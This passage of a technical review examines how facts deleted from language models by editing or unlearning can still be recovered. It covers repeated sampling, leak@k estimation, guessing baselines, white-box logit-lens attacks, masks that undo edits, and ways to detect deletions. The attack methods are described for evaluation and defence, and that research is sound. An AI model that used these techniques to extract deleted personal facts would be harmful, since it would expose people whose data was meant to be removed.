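The experiments also involved only one deletion at a time. In the first version of their paper, Patil and colleagues argued that this was a sensible starting point because deleting even one fact proved difficult. The results do not show whether a fact becomes easier or harder to recover after many edits to the same model.

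Finally, the models are small and old. GPT-J is still used in this research. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026), which mainly studies white-box attacks, uses it alongside Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which are newer but also small by current standards. Some evidence suggests that larger models resist the attack better. In *Unlearning Sensitive Information in Multimodal LLMs*, Patil, Sung and colleagues (2025) extended the attack to a model that handles both images and text, and found that the version with 13 billion weights resisted it better after a deletion edit than the version with 7 billion. The 2023 results do not show this pattern, since with ROME the smallest of the three models leaked least. But those three models come from different families, and the edit worked much less well on Llama-2 than on the other two.

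## Why does repeated sampling find answers that accuracy scores miss?

Testers usually measure accuracy from one reply per question, generated by greedy decoding, so the score depends only on the model's most probable answer. Suppose that after an edit to delete the fact that Ilse Marden lives in Leeds, the model completes "Ilse Marden lives in the city of" with "York" 60% of the time, other wrong cities 38% of the time, and "Leeds" 2% of the time. Greedy decoding gives "York" on every run, so accuracy on the deleted fact is zero, but someone who keeps sampling replies will eventually see "Leeds".

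### How a small leak grows

Let p be the probability that one sampled reply reveals the answer. One reply misses it with probability 1 − p, and k independent replies all miss it with probability (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>. The chance that at least one of them reveals it is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If each reply has a 2% chance of revealing "Leeds", an attacker who samples twenty replies will see it at least once 33% of the time. The attacker needs 35 replies for an even chance and 114 for a 90% chance. The same model can have an accuracy of zero and a recovery rate of 33%, because accuracy is based on a single reply and the recovery rate counts a success if any of the twenty replies contains the answer.

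Greedy decoding can also miss longer answers because the most probable token at each step does not always lead to the most probable sequence. In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) gave models the first 50 tokens of a training passage and checked whether they reproduced the next 50. In one example from Pythia 12B, the correct token was the model's top choice for 36 steps and its second choice at the next. Greedy decoding took the wrong token there and never returned to the passage. With sampling, the model had a 16.2% chance of reproducing all 50 tokens, so an attacker would need about six attempts on average.

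*Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan et al., 2025) describes a similar case in a model that developers had trained to forget some news articles. The question was how much a practical driving test costs in Northern Ireland, and the answer was £45.50. After the pound sign, the model gave "4" an average probability of 0.18, but it gave the final "0" an average probability of 0.86. These averages appear to come from only two leaking replies, which is too few to measure the effect. They suggest that the chance of leaking a long answer depends mostly on its first few tokens, because the rest become likely once the model has produced those.

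### Several paraphrases, several chances

The same arithmetic applies to paraphrases. If an edit holds on 95% of paraphrases and its failures are independent, an attacker who tries four paraphrases has an 18.5% chance (1 − 0.95⁴) of finding at least one where the edit fails. With ten paraphrases, the chance is 40%.

Even when a paraphrase gets past the edit, the model does not always give the answer. If it says "Leeds" 30% of the time, five replies to that paraphrase will include "Leeds" 83% of the time. Accounting for the other 17% lowers the attacker's overall success rate with four paraphrases from 18.5% to about 16%.

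This calculation assumes that the edit fails independently on each paraphrase, but an edit that is weak for one fact may fail on many similar wordings of it. In the extreme case, the edit holds on every paraphrase of 95% of the facts and fails on every paraphrase of the rest, so four paraphrases expose the same 5% of facts as one. For an edit with a 5% failure rate, the share of facts that four paraphrases expose is probably between 5% and 18.5%.

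An attacker can recover many deleted facts even if each prompt has only a small chance of revealing one. Patil and colleagues recovered 29% of the facts they had deleted from GPT-J, using four paraphrases per fact. If the paraphrases leaked independently, a success rate of about 8% per paraphrase would be enough to produce that result.

### Some facts leak far more than others

The formula holds for a single fact with a known leak probability, but applying it to an average over many facts can be very misleading. The table compares two invented models that each reveal a deleted answer in 2% of replies on average.

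| Replies per fact | Recovered if every fact leaks at 2% | Recovered if one fact in ten leaks at 20% and the rest never leak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 6.7% |
| 20 | 33.2% | 9.9% |
| 100 | 86.7% | 10.0% |

In the model with unequal leakage, recovery soon levels off at 10%, because by then the attacker has found nearly every fact that leaks. For a given average leak rate, recovery from more than one reply is always highest when all facts leak equally. The average is also a poor guide to any particular person's risk. If Ms Marden's city is one of the facts that leak at 20%, twenty replies will reveal it 99% of the time.

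The results on edited models look more like the right-hand column. If every fact had leaked at the same rate, the 29% that Patil and colleagues recovered from 20 replies would imply a leak rate of 1.7% per reply, and recovery should have reached 40% by 30 replies. Instead it levelled off, which suggests that the edits left some facts exposed and hid others well. However, the number of paraphrases changed along with the number of replies, which may also have affected recovery.

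Small samples usually miss rare leaks. A fact that leaks in one reply out of a thousand has only a 2% chance of appearing within 20 replies, but a 63% chance within 1,000.

### Measuring the worst of k replies

Reisizadeh and colleagues proposed leak@k as a standard way to measure this risk. A tester samples replies to one question and gives each a score S between 0 and 1 for how much of the answer it reveals. The measure is the expected score of the most revealing of k replies:

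$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{1\le j\le k} S_j\right]$$

If each reply is scored yes or no, leak@k is the probability that at least one of the k replies reveals the answer, as in the formula above. The tester then averages this probability over questions.

The obvious way to estimate it is to sample k replies and record the highest score. This is right on average, but for one question with yes-or-no scores the result is always 0 or 1, so it is very noisy. Patil and colleagues in effect did this when they collected one set of 20 replies per fact. Reisizadeh and colleagues instead sample a larger number of replies, n, and count how many of them leak, c. For yes-or-no scores, their estimate is

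$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The denominator is the number of ways to choose k replies from the n, and the numerator is the number of ways to choose k replies that do not leak. The estimate is therefore the share of sets of k replies that contain at least one leak.

Suppose that 4 of 200 replies name Leeds, and the tester wants leak@20. The fraction simplifies to

$$\frac{180\times179\times178\times177}{200\times199\times198\times197}\approx 0.654$$

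and the estimate is 34.6%. Putting the observed rate of 4/200 straight into the earlier formula would give 33.2%. That shortcut is slightly too low on average, because the curve flattens as p rises: overestimating p adds less to the result than underestimating it by the same amount takes away. Reisizadeh and colleagues prove that their estimator has no such bias. Twenty replies picked at random from 200 independent ones are themselves twenty independent replies, so the share of sets without a leak is, on average, exactly (1 − p)<sup>20</sup>.

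The method also works for graded scores. If three replies score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the highest scores in the three possible pairs are 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9. The estimate of leak@2 is the mean of these, about 0.77.

If none of the 200 replies leaks, the estimator gives zero for every k. But a model with a true leak rate of 1.5% would produce no leaks in 200 replies about 5% of the time, and 128 replies from that model would reveal the answer roughly 85% of the time. A tester who wants to rule out rare leaks therefore needs many more samples than the attacker is assumed to have.

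### What repeated sampling found after unlearning

Reisizadeh and colleagues tested leak@k mainly on unlearning methods. Their largest set of results uses TOFU, 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They started with a version of Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about one billion weights, that had been fine-tuned on all 200 authors. Each unlearning method was meant to remove what the model had learned about 20 authors, covered by 400 questions, and keep what it had learned about the other 180. The researchers sampled 200 replies to each of the 400 questions, or 80,000 per model.

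A second language model judged whether each reply implied the correct answer, and replies that did counted as leaks. Word overlap would have been a poor substitute because TOFU's answers are full sentences in which only a few words matter. For example, a reply that wrongly gave an author's genre as fantasy instead of historical fiction still had an overlap score of 0.8 out of 1.

GradDiff, or gradient difference, combines gradient ascent with training on a retain set. NPO, or negative preference optimisation, penalises the model for giving the unwanted answers a high probability compared with the original model. The results below for both methods use a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 1, which leave the model's probabilities unchanged.

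| Model | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 32 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.791 | 0.886 |
| GradDiff | 0.261 | 0.570 | 0.725 | 0.835 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.629 | 0.745 |

With one reply per question, the NPO model revealed 72% as much as the original model. With 128 replies, it revealed 84% as much, so the unlearning looked less effective the more often the researchers asked. Some of the correct answers must be guesses, since even a model never trained on these authors gets some right. The results varied little over 25 runs with different random seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.001 for one reply and 0.007 for 128. Reisizadeh and colleagues label the model in those runs as one trained with their own defence, but the scores match plain GradDiff.

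Leakage also varied widely between questions. If every question had leaked at NPO's average rate of 0.206, eight replies would have revealed 84% of the answers, but they actually revealed 48%. Because the scores are yes or no, the first two points on the curve, 0.206 at k = 1 and 0.293 at k = 2, are enough to calculate the standard deviation of leak rates across the 400 questions. It is about 0.28, larger than the mean.

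Reisizadeh and colleagues summarise the whole curve with a fitted formula, in which L<sub>k</sub> is leak@k:

$$L_k = 1-(1-L_1)\,k^{-\gamma}$$

For NPO, γ is 0.223, so each doubling of the number of replies reduces the unrevealed share by about 14%. For GradDiff, γ is 0.293 and the reduction is about 18%. If every answer leaked at the same rate, the unrevealed share would fall much faster, by a constant factor with each reply. The fitted curve never becomes flat, unlike the one in the invented example, where nine facts in ten never leaked. The 400 questions seem to have a wide range of leak rates, including many low ones, so attackers keep finding new answers but need more and more replies to find each one.

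With greedy decoding, the NPO model gave the right answer to 19.0% of the questions, close to the average of 20.5% for sampled replies in the same comparison. The averages are similar because sampling made some questions leak more and others leak less, and a tester who compared only the averages would miss both changes. Reisizadeh and colleagues split the questions into the 81% that looked safe under greedy decoding and the 19% that leaked. With sampling, the safe-looking questions leaked in 10.7% of replies on average, while the others leaked in only 62.4%.

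Scores rise with k on questions about news articles as well as on those about invented authors. On MUSE-News, a set of questions about BBC articles, the score for NPO rose from 0.23 with one reply to 0.94 with 128, and the score for GradDiff rose from 0.22 to 0.93. These scores measure word overlap with short answers, so they include partial matches.

These results come from unlearning methods rather than model edits. The arithmetic and the estimator apply unchanged to edits, since neither depends on how a developer altered the weights, but the leak rates do not carry over. NPO and GradDiff tried to remove 400 answers at once, whereas each of Patil and colleagues' edits targeted one answer to one prompt. Reisizadeh and colleagues also repeated the same questions without rewording them. Repeating the edited prompt recovers little after a ROME edit, so for edits it is better to apply leak@k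 to each of several paraphrases.

### Two other measures

Hayes and colleagues developed a related measure for memorised training text, which they call (n, p)-discoverable extraction. It turns the question round and asks how many attempts, n, an attacker needs to extract a passage at least once with a chosen probability, p. If one attempt succeeds with probability p<sub>z</sub>, then

$$n \ge \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-p_z)}$$

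This is the formula for repeated sampling solved for the number of replies. The tester can use it without sampling, by feeding the correct passage to the model and multiplying the probabilities of its tokens to get p<sub>z</sub>. This takes one pass through the model instead of hundreds of replies, and it gives an exact value even for very rare leaks. The tester must know the answer and have access to token probabilities, so the method suits a developer better than an outside regulator. The calculation also covers only one exact wording, so it would miss a reply that gave the same fact in other words.

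Hayes and colleagues applied the measure to 10,000 passages from the Enron emails, which were in the models' training data. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of the passages from Pythia 2.8B, while the highest rate with repeated sampling was 9.04%. For Pythia 12B, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. Choosing between models by their greedy scores could also go wrong, because Pythia 1B leaked more than GPT-Neo 1.3B under greedy decoding but less under repeated sampling.

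Greedy decoding can also overstate the risk. If "Leeds" has a probability of 0.30 and every other city has a lower one, greedy decoding always returns "Leeds", but a single sampled reply returns it only 30% of the time. On Pythia 2.8B, when Hayes and colleagues required at least an even chance of extraction, the measured rate stayed below the greedy rate until the attacker had about 17 attempts. A provider that strictly limits the number of queries may therefore face less risk than greedy decoding would indicate.

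*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) adapts this measure to models that do not have to generate text from left to right, by multiplying the probabilities in the order the model fills in the tokens.

*A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) focuses more on guarantees and presents a binary leakage bound, which is the highest leak rate compatible with the number of leaks in a sample at a chosen confidence level. For 4 leaks in 200 replies, the observed rate is 2%, but the upper bound at 95% confidence is about 4.5%. At that rate, 20 replies would reveal the answer 60% of the time, compared with the leak@20 estimate of 34.6%. The estimate is better for comparing two editing methods, while the bound is more useful to a regulator deciding whether a particular deletion is good enough.

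Scholten and colleagues applied the bound to a version of Llama 2 that developers had trained to forget Harry Potter. With greedy decoding, the knowledge seemed to be gone, but the bound was above 10% for 38% of the questions. For those questions, the sample could not rule out leaks in more than 10% of replies, though the true rate may have been lower. In another test, they sampled 1,024 replies to one TOFU question and found that pairs of unlearning methods with the same greedy score had very different distributions of sampled scores.

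They also offer a version of the bound for graded scores, but it is too loose for rare leaks. With 1,024 replies and 95% confidence, this bound is at least 3.8%, even if no reply reveals anything. For use during development, they suggest a simpler score, the mean leakage plus twice its standard deviation.

Reisizadeh and colleagues object that this approach measures leakage per reply and so does not show how the risk grows when an attacker keeps asking. The objection is fair for the simpler score but weaker for the binary bound, because anyone can put the bound for a single question into the repeated-sampling formula, as in the Leeds example.

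### Better prompts for edited models

Two studies from 2026 attack edited models by changing the input, and only one depends on sampling several replies. In the other, *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) looked only at the model's top prediction. They trained a single prefix on 1,000 overwritten facts to push an edited model back towards its old answers, then placed it before prompts about 1,000 other overwritten facts. Across three models and five editing methods, a prefix made of ordinary text restored the model's earlier top prediction for 49.0% of these facts. A prefix made of numerical vectors, which an attacker cannot type into a chat window, restored 80.07%.

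These attacks needed only one guess per fact, so accuracy scores miss old answers because of the standard prompt as well as greedy decoding. However, training the prefix requires the model's weights and the original answers to many other edited facts. An attack also counts as successful if it matches what the model predicted before the edit, which was not necessarily true. The prefixes also raised unedited models' average share of correct answers from 35.8% to 55.1%, so some of the effect may come from making models better at recalling facts in general.

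*The Tokens Remember* (2026) uses repeated sampling but varies how the question is split into tokens instead of its wording. A model normally splits a given text in one standard way, but other splits spell out the same words. In one example, researchers had used AlphaEdit, a newer relative of MEMIT, to change a Llama 3 model's answer from "George Orwell" to "George R.R. Martin". The standard split gave Martin, one alternative split gave Orwell, and another gave a third name, Michael Moorcock. An attacker who tried all three splits would have the original answer among the candidates but couldn't tell from these replies alone whether it was Orwell or Moorcock.

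## How much of the recovery is lucky guessing?

With twenty guesses, a person can often name a stranger's native language without consulting a model, and can do even better at naming the country a city is in if the city has a Spanish-sounding name. Suppose an edited model produces twenty candidates for the language in which Petra Voss writes her novels, and the correct answer, "Czech", is among them. The model may have leaked a fact about her, or it may only have listed languages that European novelists tend to write in. AttackSuccess@B counts both as recoveries. To tell them apart, a tester needs the guessing baseline, which is the success rate of the same attack against a model that never learned the fact.

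### What twenty guesses are worth

Suppose a test set asks which city each of 1,000 people works in, and the 20 most common cities account for 60% of the answers. An attacker who ignores the model and guesses those 20 cities every time scores 60%. An attack that scores 70% therefore beats a fixed list by only ten percentage points.

The rephrasing attack would get less than 60% by luck, because it samples replies, which can repeat, instead of submitting twenty different cities. Suppose each of the 20 common cities is the answer for 3% of people, and each of 400 smaller ones for 0.1%. If a model has learned these frequencies but nothing about the individuals, twenty sampled replies will include any particular common city 46% of the time (1 − 0.97<sup>20</sup>) and any particular small one 2% of the time, which gives an overall success rate of about 28%. The baseline for one relation can thus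 be 60% or 28%, depending on whether the guesser submits different cities or samples replies, so it has to come from the same procedure as the attack.

Models do guess in this way on CounterFact. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, examined 1,209 CounterFact facts that an earlier study had selected because GPT2-XL completes them correctly. They judged that 510 of these answers (42%) probably rested on shallow cues in the prompt. For example, a model may place someone with a Swedish-sounding name in Sweden, or answer "London" after "was born in" whoever the subject is. Similarly, in "The Autonomous University of Madrid is in", an example from Patil and colleagues, the university's name indicates the country. A separate check, based on views of each subject's Wikipedia page, suggested that the model was unlikely to have memorised 365 of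 the 1,209 facts (30%), which may overlap with the 510.

An answer that recurs across paraphrases may not be a memory either. Saynova and colleagues invented people, about whom no model could have learned anything. They then looked for answers that were among the model's top three for at least five paraphrases of a question. GPT2-XL gave such answers, apparently driven by a single cue, for 1,868 of the invented facts.

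### A measured baseline

The leak@k study by Reisizadeh and colleagues includes a model close to the ideal control, called "Retrain", which was trained without the 20 invented authors that the unlearned models had to forget. Any correct answer it gives about these authors is a guess or an inference. The table compares it with the original model and three unlearning methods, including BLUR-NPO, a variant of NPO that ranks the goals of forgetting and retaining instead of adding them together.

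| Model | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 32 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.791 | 0.886 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.629 | 0.745 |
| Retrained without the 20 authors | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.508 | 0.622 |
| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.204 | 0.372 | 0.602 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.437 | 0.552 |

The retrained model, which never saw the authors, still gets 62% of the answers right at least once when it replies 128 times to each question. That makes the NPO model's 74.5% much less alarming. The effect of training on these authors is the difference between the original and retrained models, which is 11.9 percentage points with one reply and 26.4 with 128. The NPO model beats the retrained model by 3.7 points with one reply and 12.3 with 128, so about 31% of the training effect remains after NPO with one reply and about 47% with 128.

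Without the correction for guessing, these shares were 72% and 84%, so guessing accounts for a large part of those figures. But the corrected share still rises at every step in the table, from 31% to 38%, 43% and 47%, which shows that repeated sampling does bring out knowledge that NPO failed to remove.

Larger budgets also produce more lucky guesses. The gap between the original and retrained models is widest at 32 replies, at 0.283, and then begins to shrink because any model that gives the right answer some small probability will eventually produce it. With enough replies, both models would give the right answer and the gap would disappear.

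Greedy decoding excludes most lucky guesses. The retrained model answered 8.3% of the questions correctly under greedy decoding, but 16.8% of its sampled replies were correct. For the other seven models in that comparison, the two rates differed by at most 3.5 percentage points. A likely reason for the retrained model's larger gap is that it spreads its probability over many plausible answers, and the top one is usually wrong. A correct greedy answer is therefore better evidence of knowledge than one correct reply out of 128 samples.

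The retrained model's successes may not all be luck. One of the news questions is about the new number for bus route 666 to Hel, in Poland. The retrained model gave the correct answer, 669, within 64 replies, perhaps because a nearby number is a natural guess. It also gave the correct figure for job cuts at Vodafone, 11,000, within 128 replies. That figure is harder to guess, and another article in the retained data may have mentioned it. Even then, the retrained model is the right comparison for a developer who has promised to remove particular documents. But Ms Marden wants her city removed wherever the model learned it, so if the retained data also mentioned it, the retrained model would set the baseline too high.

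### What the 2023 percentages leave open

Patil and colleagues report no guessing baseline for their attacks on edited models. Their 29.0% recovery rate for GPT-J after ROME edits therefore includes both facts that survived the edit and answers the model would have guessed for a subject it knew nothing about.

The choice of facts may have made lucky guesses more common. The experiment used only facts that GPT-J already answered correctly, which could include answers it had guessed. If GPT-J knew 26% of the CounterFact answers and correctly guessed another 8%, for a total of 34%, guesses would account for nearly a quarter of the facts in the experiment. Those facts would also be the easiest to guess again from a paraphrase.

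Correcting for lucky guesses could change the results considerably. If the true baseline for lucky guessing were 15%, an invented figure, subtracting it would reduce recovery from 29.0% to 14.0% for ROME, from 49.3% to 34.3% for MEMIT, and from 75.8% to 60.8% where the edit had practically no effect. ROME would leave 23% of the recoverable knowledge in place instead of 38%, and MEMIT 56% instead of 65%. The subtraction probably overcorrects, because an edit that makes a model reply "dummy" also blocks lucky guesses.

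MEMIT leaks more than ROME in both versions. Comparisons between editing objectives are similarly reliable when the model, facts and attack are the same, because both objectives start with the same chance of a lucky guess. Lucky guessing may change the ratio between two scores, but not their order. Comparisons between datasets are less reliable, because the lower recovery on zsRE could be entirely due to its answers being harder to guess. Comparisons between models are also less reliable, because the facts were filtered separately for each model.

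### Controls that would settle it

Retraining GPT-J 587 times to get a clean baseline for 587 facts is impractical. A control that needs less compute is to run the whole attack on invented subjects like those of Saynova and colleagues. To check whether "cello" is a real leak about Tomas Reyl, a tester could ask the same questions about a few dozen invented musicians with similar names and count how often "cello" appears. A tester could also teach the model invented facts by fine-tuning and then delete them. The baseline then requires repeating only the fine-tuning without those facts, as the TOFU experiments do.

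Two other controls need no new queries. The tester can score a fixed list of the B most frequent answers for each relation, which shows how often an attacker could guess correctly without the model. Or the tester can check each candidate set against the answers to other questions about the same relation. If the sets that an attack collects for pianists and violinists contain "cello" 20% of the time, finding it in Mr Reyl's set is weak evidence that the attack recovered the fact. Neither control accounts for hints in the subject's name, so both may set the baseline too low.

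Lucky guessing hardly matters when an answer has many possible values. Twenty random guesses at a seven-digit phone number have a 1 in 500,000 chance of including the right one, so even a 1% recovery rate would be strong evidence of a leak. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) relies on this when it adds codes to training samples and checks whether the model's replies contain them. But editing researchers mostly want to know about ordinary facts that appear in many documents, and a planted code may not behave like those facts.

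Exposure, the score that Carlini and colleagues calculate from a secret's rank among all possible secrets, has a guessing baseline built in. If the secret is random and the model never saw it, every rank is equally likely, so the chance of an exposure of at least x is

$$2^{-x}$$

Half of all unseen secrets have an exposure of 1 or more, but only one in 1,024 has an exposure of 10 or more. In *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure*, Jagielski (2023) also puts exposure at about 1 for a secret in the middle of the ranking, which is the average position of secrets the model has not memorised. He warns that exposure can be confusing when researchers combine it over several secrets. The mean exposure of unseen secrets is about 1.44 because a few rank high by luck and raise the average.

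"English" will rank high for almost any novelist, so the tester needs to adjust for ordinary facts by comparing the answer's rank for the real subject with its rank for invented ones. If "Czech" ranks 5th for Petra Voss and 40th for invented novelists with similar names, the model's ranking for Voss narrows the search eightfold, which is worth log<sub>2</sub>(40/5) = 3 on the exposure scale. This comparison picks up weak traces that twenty sampled replies would miss, but it requires access to token probabilities. A high rank also does not mean that the model will output the answer, so *Unmasking the Secret Code* measures recovery separately.

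### When the answer is too well hidden

In the table above, BLUR-NPO scores below the retrained model at every number of replies. A model that had never seen the data would guess the right answer more often, so these low scores are a trace of the unlearning, not a sign of especially thorough deletion. Matching the retrained model at one number of replies also doesn't mean a method matches it at others. LoUK is close to the retrained model with 128 replies, at 0.602 against 0.622, but far below it with one, at 0.049 against 0.169.

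Attackers can use such traces to find out that a developer removed something. *MUSE* (2024), the benchmark that contains the news questions, tested eight unlearning methods for signs that the forgotten text had been in the training data. Most left such signs, some by removing too little and others by pushing the text's probability to an extreme not seen in the retrained model. *Boundary Unlearning* (2023) describes the same problem in image classifiers as the "Streisand effect", in which an attempt to hide something draws attention to it. In that case, the sign was that a privacy attack succeeded far less often than it did against a retrained model.

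Two recent studies of language models cover attackers who see only the replies. Chen, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, trained simple classifiers that could tell unlearned models from the originals by their outputs. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, scored how abnormal a model's replies looked, then tested whether the scores separated questions about forgotten data from other questions. For GradDiff, an attacker shown one question of each kind could pick out the forgotten one about 87% of the time, against 50% by chance. Across the methods they tested, the attacker's advantage over chance ranged from 10 to 37 percentage points. With several methods, replies about forgotten data looked more normal than the rest, and an attacker who notices this can treat the more normal replies as the sign of forgotten data.

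Ordinary accuracy can miss even obvious signs that a model has been altered. On four-option questions about hazardous biology, an NPO model in the study by Reisizadeh and colleagues scored 26%, close to the 25% expected from blind guessing, and more replies did not raise the score. When the researchers added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the model chose it 94.2% of the time, against 12.4% for the original model. In free text, it wrote that the United States had tested anti-crop weapons under code names, then printed a row of asterisks in place of each name. A deletion edit with "dummy" as its target is just as conspicuous, because anyone who gets that reply to "Tomas Reyl plays the" can infer that somebody edited the fact.

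These studies show attackers detecting a deletion, not recovering the deleted answer. Arithmetic suggests that an answer's absence from the model's replies could sometimes reveal it, though this is an inference and not a finding of the studies. Suppose an ignorant model would name each of twenty cities in 5% of its replies about Ms Marden, and an edit has reduced "Leeds" to zero while barely changing the others. In 200 replies, the attacker expects to see each of the other cities about ten times. The chance that any particular one of them fails to appear is 0.95<sup>200</sup>, or about 1 in 28,000, so the one missing city is almost certainly the deleted answer. The method would fail for a rare answer, which could easily be missing by chance, and it needs a good estimate of what an ignorant model would say. This edit would score as a complete success on AttackSuccess@B, because "Leeds" never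 enters the candidate set.

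## Where does the original fact survive after an edit?

An edit succeeds if the model gives the desired reply to the edited prompt, which doesn't require removing the original fact. ROME, for instance, adds a new term to a weight matrix, and the old values remain part of the sum. Several groups have looked for the original fact inside edited models, and their results mostly suggest that edits suppress facts without erasing them. The original fact could therefore leak, but these results don't show how often an attacker who sees only the model's replies would recover it.

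### Reading the intermediate layers

As a model processes a prompt, it keeps a running vector for each token, called the hidden state, and every layer adds something to it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at the final token by an output matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and converts the scores into probabilities. The logit lens, which a researcher writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies this last step early. It takes the hidden state after layer ℓ and treats it as if it were the final one:

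$$D^{(\ell)} = \text{softmax}(W_U\,h^{(\ell)})$$

Here h is the hidden state, W<sub>U</sub> is the output matrix, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The result, D, is roughly what the model would answer if it stopped at that layer. Training doesn't require intermediate states to be readable in this way, so the hidden state may still contain an answer that the logit lens misses.

When Patil and colleagues applied the logit lens to edited models, they often saw the deleted answer become one of the most probable tokens in the middle layers, then disappear by the last. Suppose that a developer has used ROME to make GPT-J, which has 28 layers, complete "Tomas Reyl plays the" with "dummy" instead of "cello". The logit lens might show this:

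| Layer | Four most probable tokens |
|---|---|
| 17 | music, same, first, instrument |
| 18 | instrument, guitar, cello, music |
| 19 | cello, violin, guitar, piano |
| 20 | cello, dummy, violin, guitar |
| 21 | dummy, cello, piano, violin |

By layer 28, "dummy" has nearly all the probability, and a customer who sends this prompt will almost never see "cello".

ROME changes layer 6 of GPT-J, well before the layers in the table. The old answer can still appear in those later layers because the edit changes only what layer 6 adds to the hidden state. What earlier layers added remains, and later layers can still use other words in the prompt.

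### Two white-box attacks

Patil and colleagues turned this observation into two attacks. Both require the model's weights and the exact prompt that the developer edited.

The Head Projection attack collects the k most probable tokens from each of several layers. For GPT-J, the best setting on 100 tuning facts was four tokens from each of layers 17 to 21, which uses up the budget of 20 guesses. In the invented example, this gives nine different candidates, including "cello".

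The Probability Delta attack subtracts each token's probability at one layer from its probability at the next, then collects the tokens whose probabilities rise or fall the most. If "cello" goes from 0.05 at layer 18 to 0.30 at layer 19, its rise of 0.25 will probably make it a candidate, even if other tokens are more probable at both layers. For GPT-J, the attack worked best when it collected the tokens with the two largest rises at each of ten layers.

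The table shows how many facts the attacks recovered with a budget of 20 after the standard deletion edit towards "dummy".

| Model and dataset | Editing method | Head Projection | Probability Delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, CounterFact | ROME | 36.8% | 37.7% |
| GPT-J, CounterFact | MEMIT | 67.1% | 72.6% |
| GPT-J, zsRE | ROME | 36.8% | 59.1% |
| GPT-J, zsRE | MEMIT | 88.6% | 88.1% |
| Llama-2-7B, CounterFact | ROME | 62.1% | 62.9% |
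| GPT2-XL, CounterFact | ROME | 28.1% | 34.3% |
| GPT2-XL, CounterFact | MEMIT | 87.0% | 89.7% |

The 38% figure in the paper's abstract is the Probability Delta result for ROME on CounterFact. The highest recovery rate for GPT-J, 89%, comes from Head Projection after MEMIT edits on zsRE. In every comparison, the attacks recovered more facts after MEMIT edits than after ROME edits, as was also true of the rephrasing attack.

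The choice of stock reply also affected how many facts could be recovered. When Patil and colleagues used "I don't know" instead of "dummy" with ROME on CounterFact, Head Projection recovered 54.9% of the facts, up from 36.8%. The Rewrite Score barely changed, so two edits with similar scores can differ greatly in what they leave in the middle layers.

As with the black-box results, Patil and colleagues report no guessing baseline for these percentages. Some of the recoveries may be luck, because the middle layers probably rank common instruments highly after "plays the", whoever the musician is.

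### One mask that reverses many edits

Finding a word in the middle layers doesn't show that the model could still use it to answer. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly by switching off part of a ROME or MEMIT overwriting edit and checking whether the old answer came back.

Holmov and colleagues used a mask, a grid of ones and zeros with the same shape as the edited weight matrix. Multiplying each weight by its entry in the mask sets some weights to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. For ROME, they trained a single mask on 3,000 edits, each with its own edited copy of the matrix. They trained it to make the original answer more probable than the new one while removing few weights and keeping the model's output close to that of the unedited model. They then applied the mask to 1,700 edits not used in training. For MEMIT, they trained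 a mask on 1,000 facts edited together and tested it on another 1,000.

| Editing method | Model | Weights removed from the layer | Unseen edits reversed | Top prediction matches unedited model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT2-XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME | LLaMA-3.2 (3B) | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME | Qwen2.5 (7B) | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT | GPT2-XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT | LLaMA-3.2 (3B) | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
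| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 (7B) | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

Before masking, the edited models preferred the original answer in at most 7.2% of cases. The mask also reversed 77% of ROME edits on GPT2-XL and 59% on LLaMA-3.2 for ten kinds of relation absent from its training. It therefore can't just encode which answers are common for the relations it was trained on.

An edit counts as "reversed" here if the original answer becomes more probable than the new one, even if both are unlikely and the model would output something else. The last column is stricter, but it compares the masked model with the unedited model, whose top prediction was not always the true answer.

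Most of the evidence suggests that the mask does not remove the new answer by damaging the layer so badly that much else is lost too. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. On GPT2-XL, ROME edits raised it from 17.8 to 44.5 on average, and the mask brought it back down to 25.7. On LLaMA-3.2, the mask raised perplexity slightly, from 9.6 to 10.1 after ROME edits and from 10.8 to 12.5 after MEMIT edits.

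The result is less surprising given that ROME only adds a term to the original matrix, so anyone who knew that term could subtract it and recover the original model exactly. The new finding is that masking the same small set of positions undoes most edits, whatever the fact, without requiring knowledge of that term. Most of these positions are not among those the edit changed most. On GPT2-XL, the average change at the masked positions was about a tenth of the average over the whole matrix.

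Holmov and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, keeping the mask in place while ROME made new edits. The success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They conclude that ROME relies on these weights and cannot easily edit without them. However, they compared the masked layer only with an intact one. To fully support their conclusion, they would also need to show that ROME still works when an equal number of randomly chosen weights are removed.

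### How later layers may hide the old answer

Holmov and colleagues explain the results through attention. In the prompt "The headquarters of Calder Optics is in", the edit acts mainly at the end of the firm's name, but the model produces its answer after "in". Attention in the later layers carries information about the firm from the name to "in".

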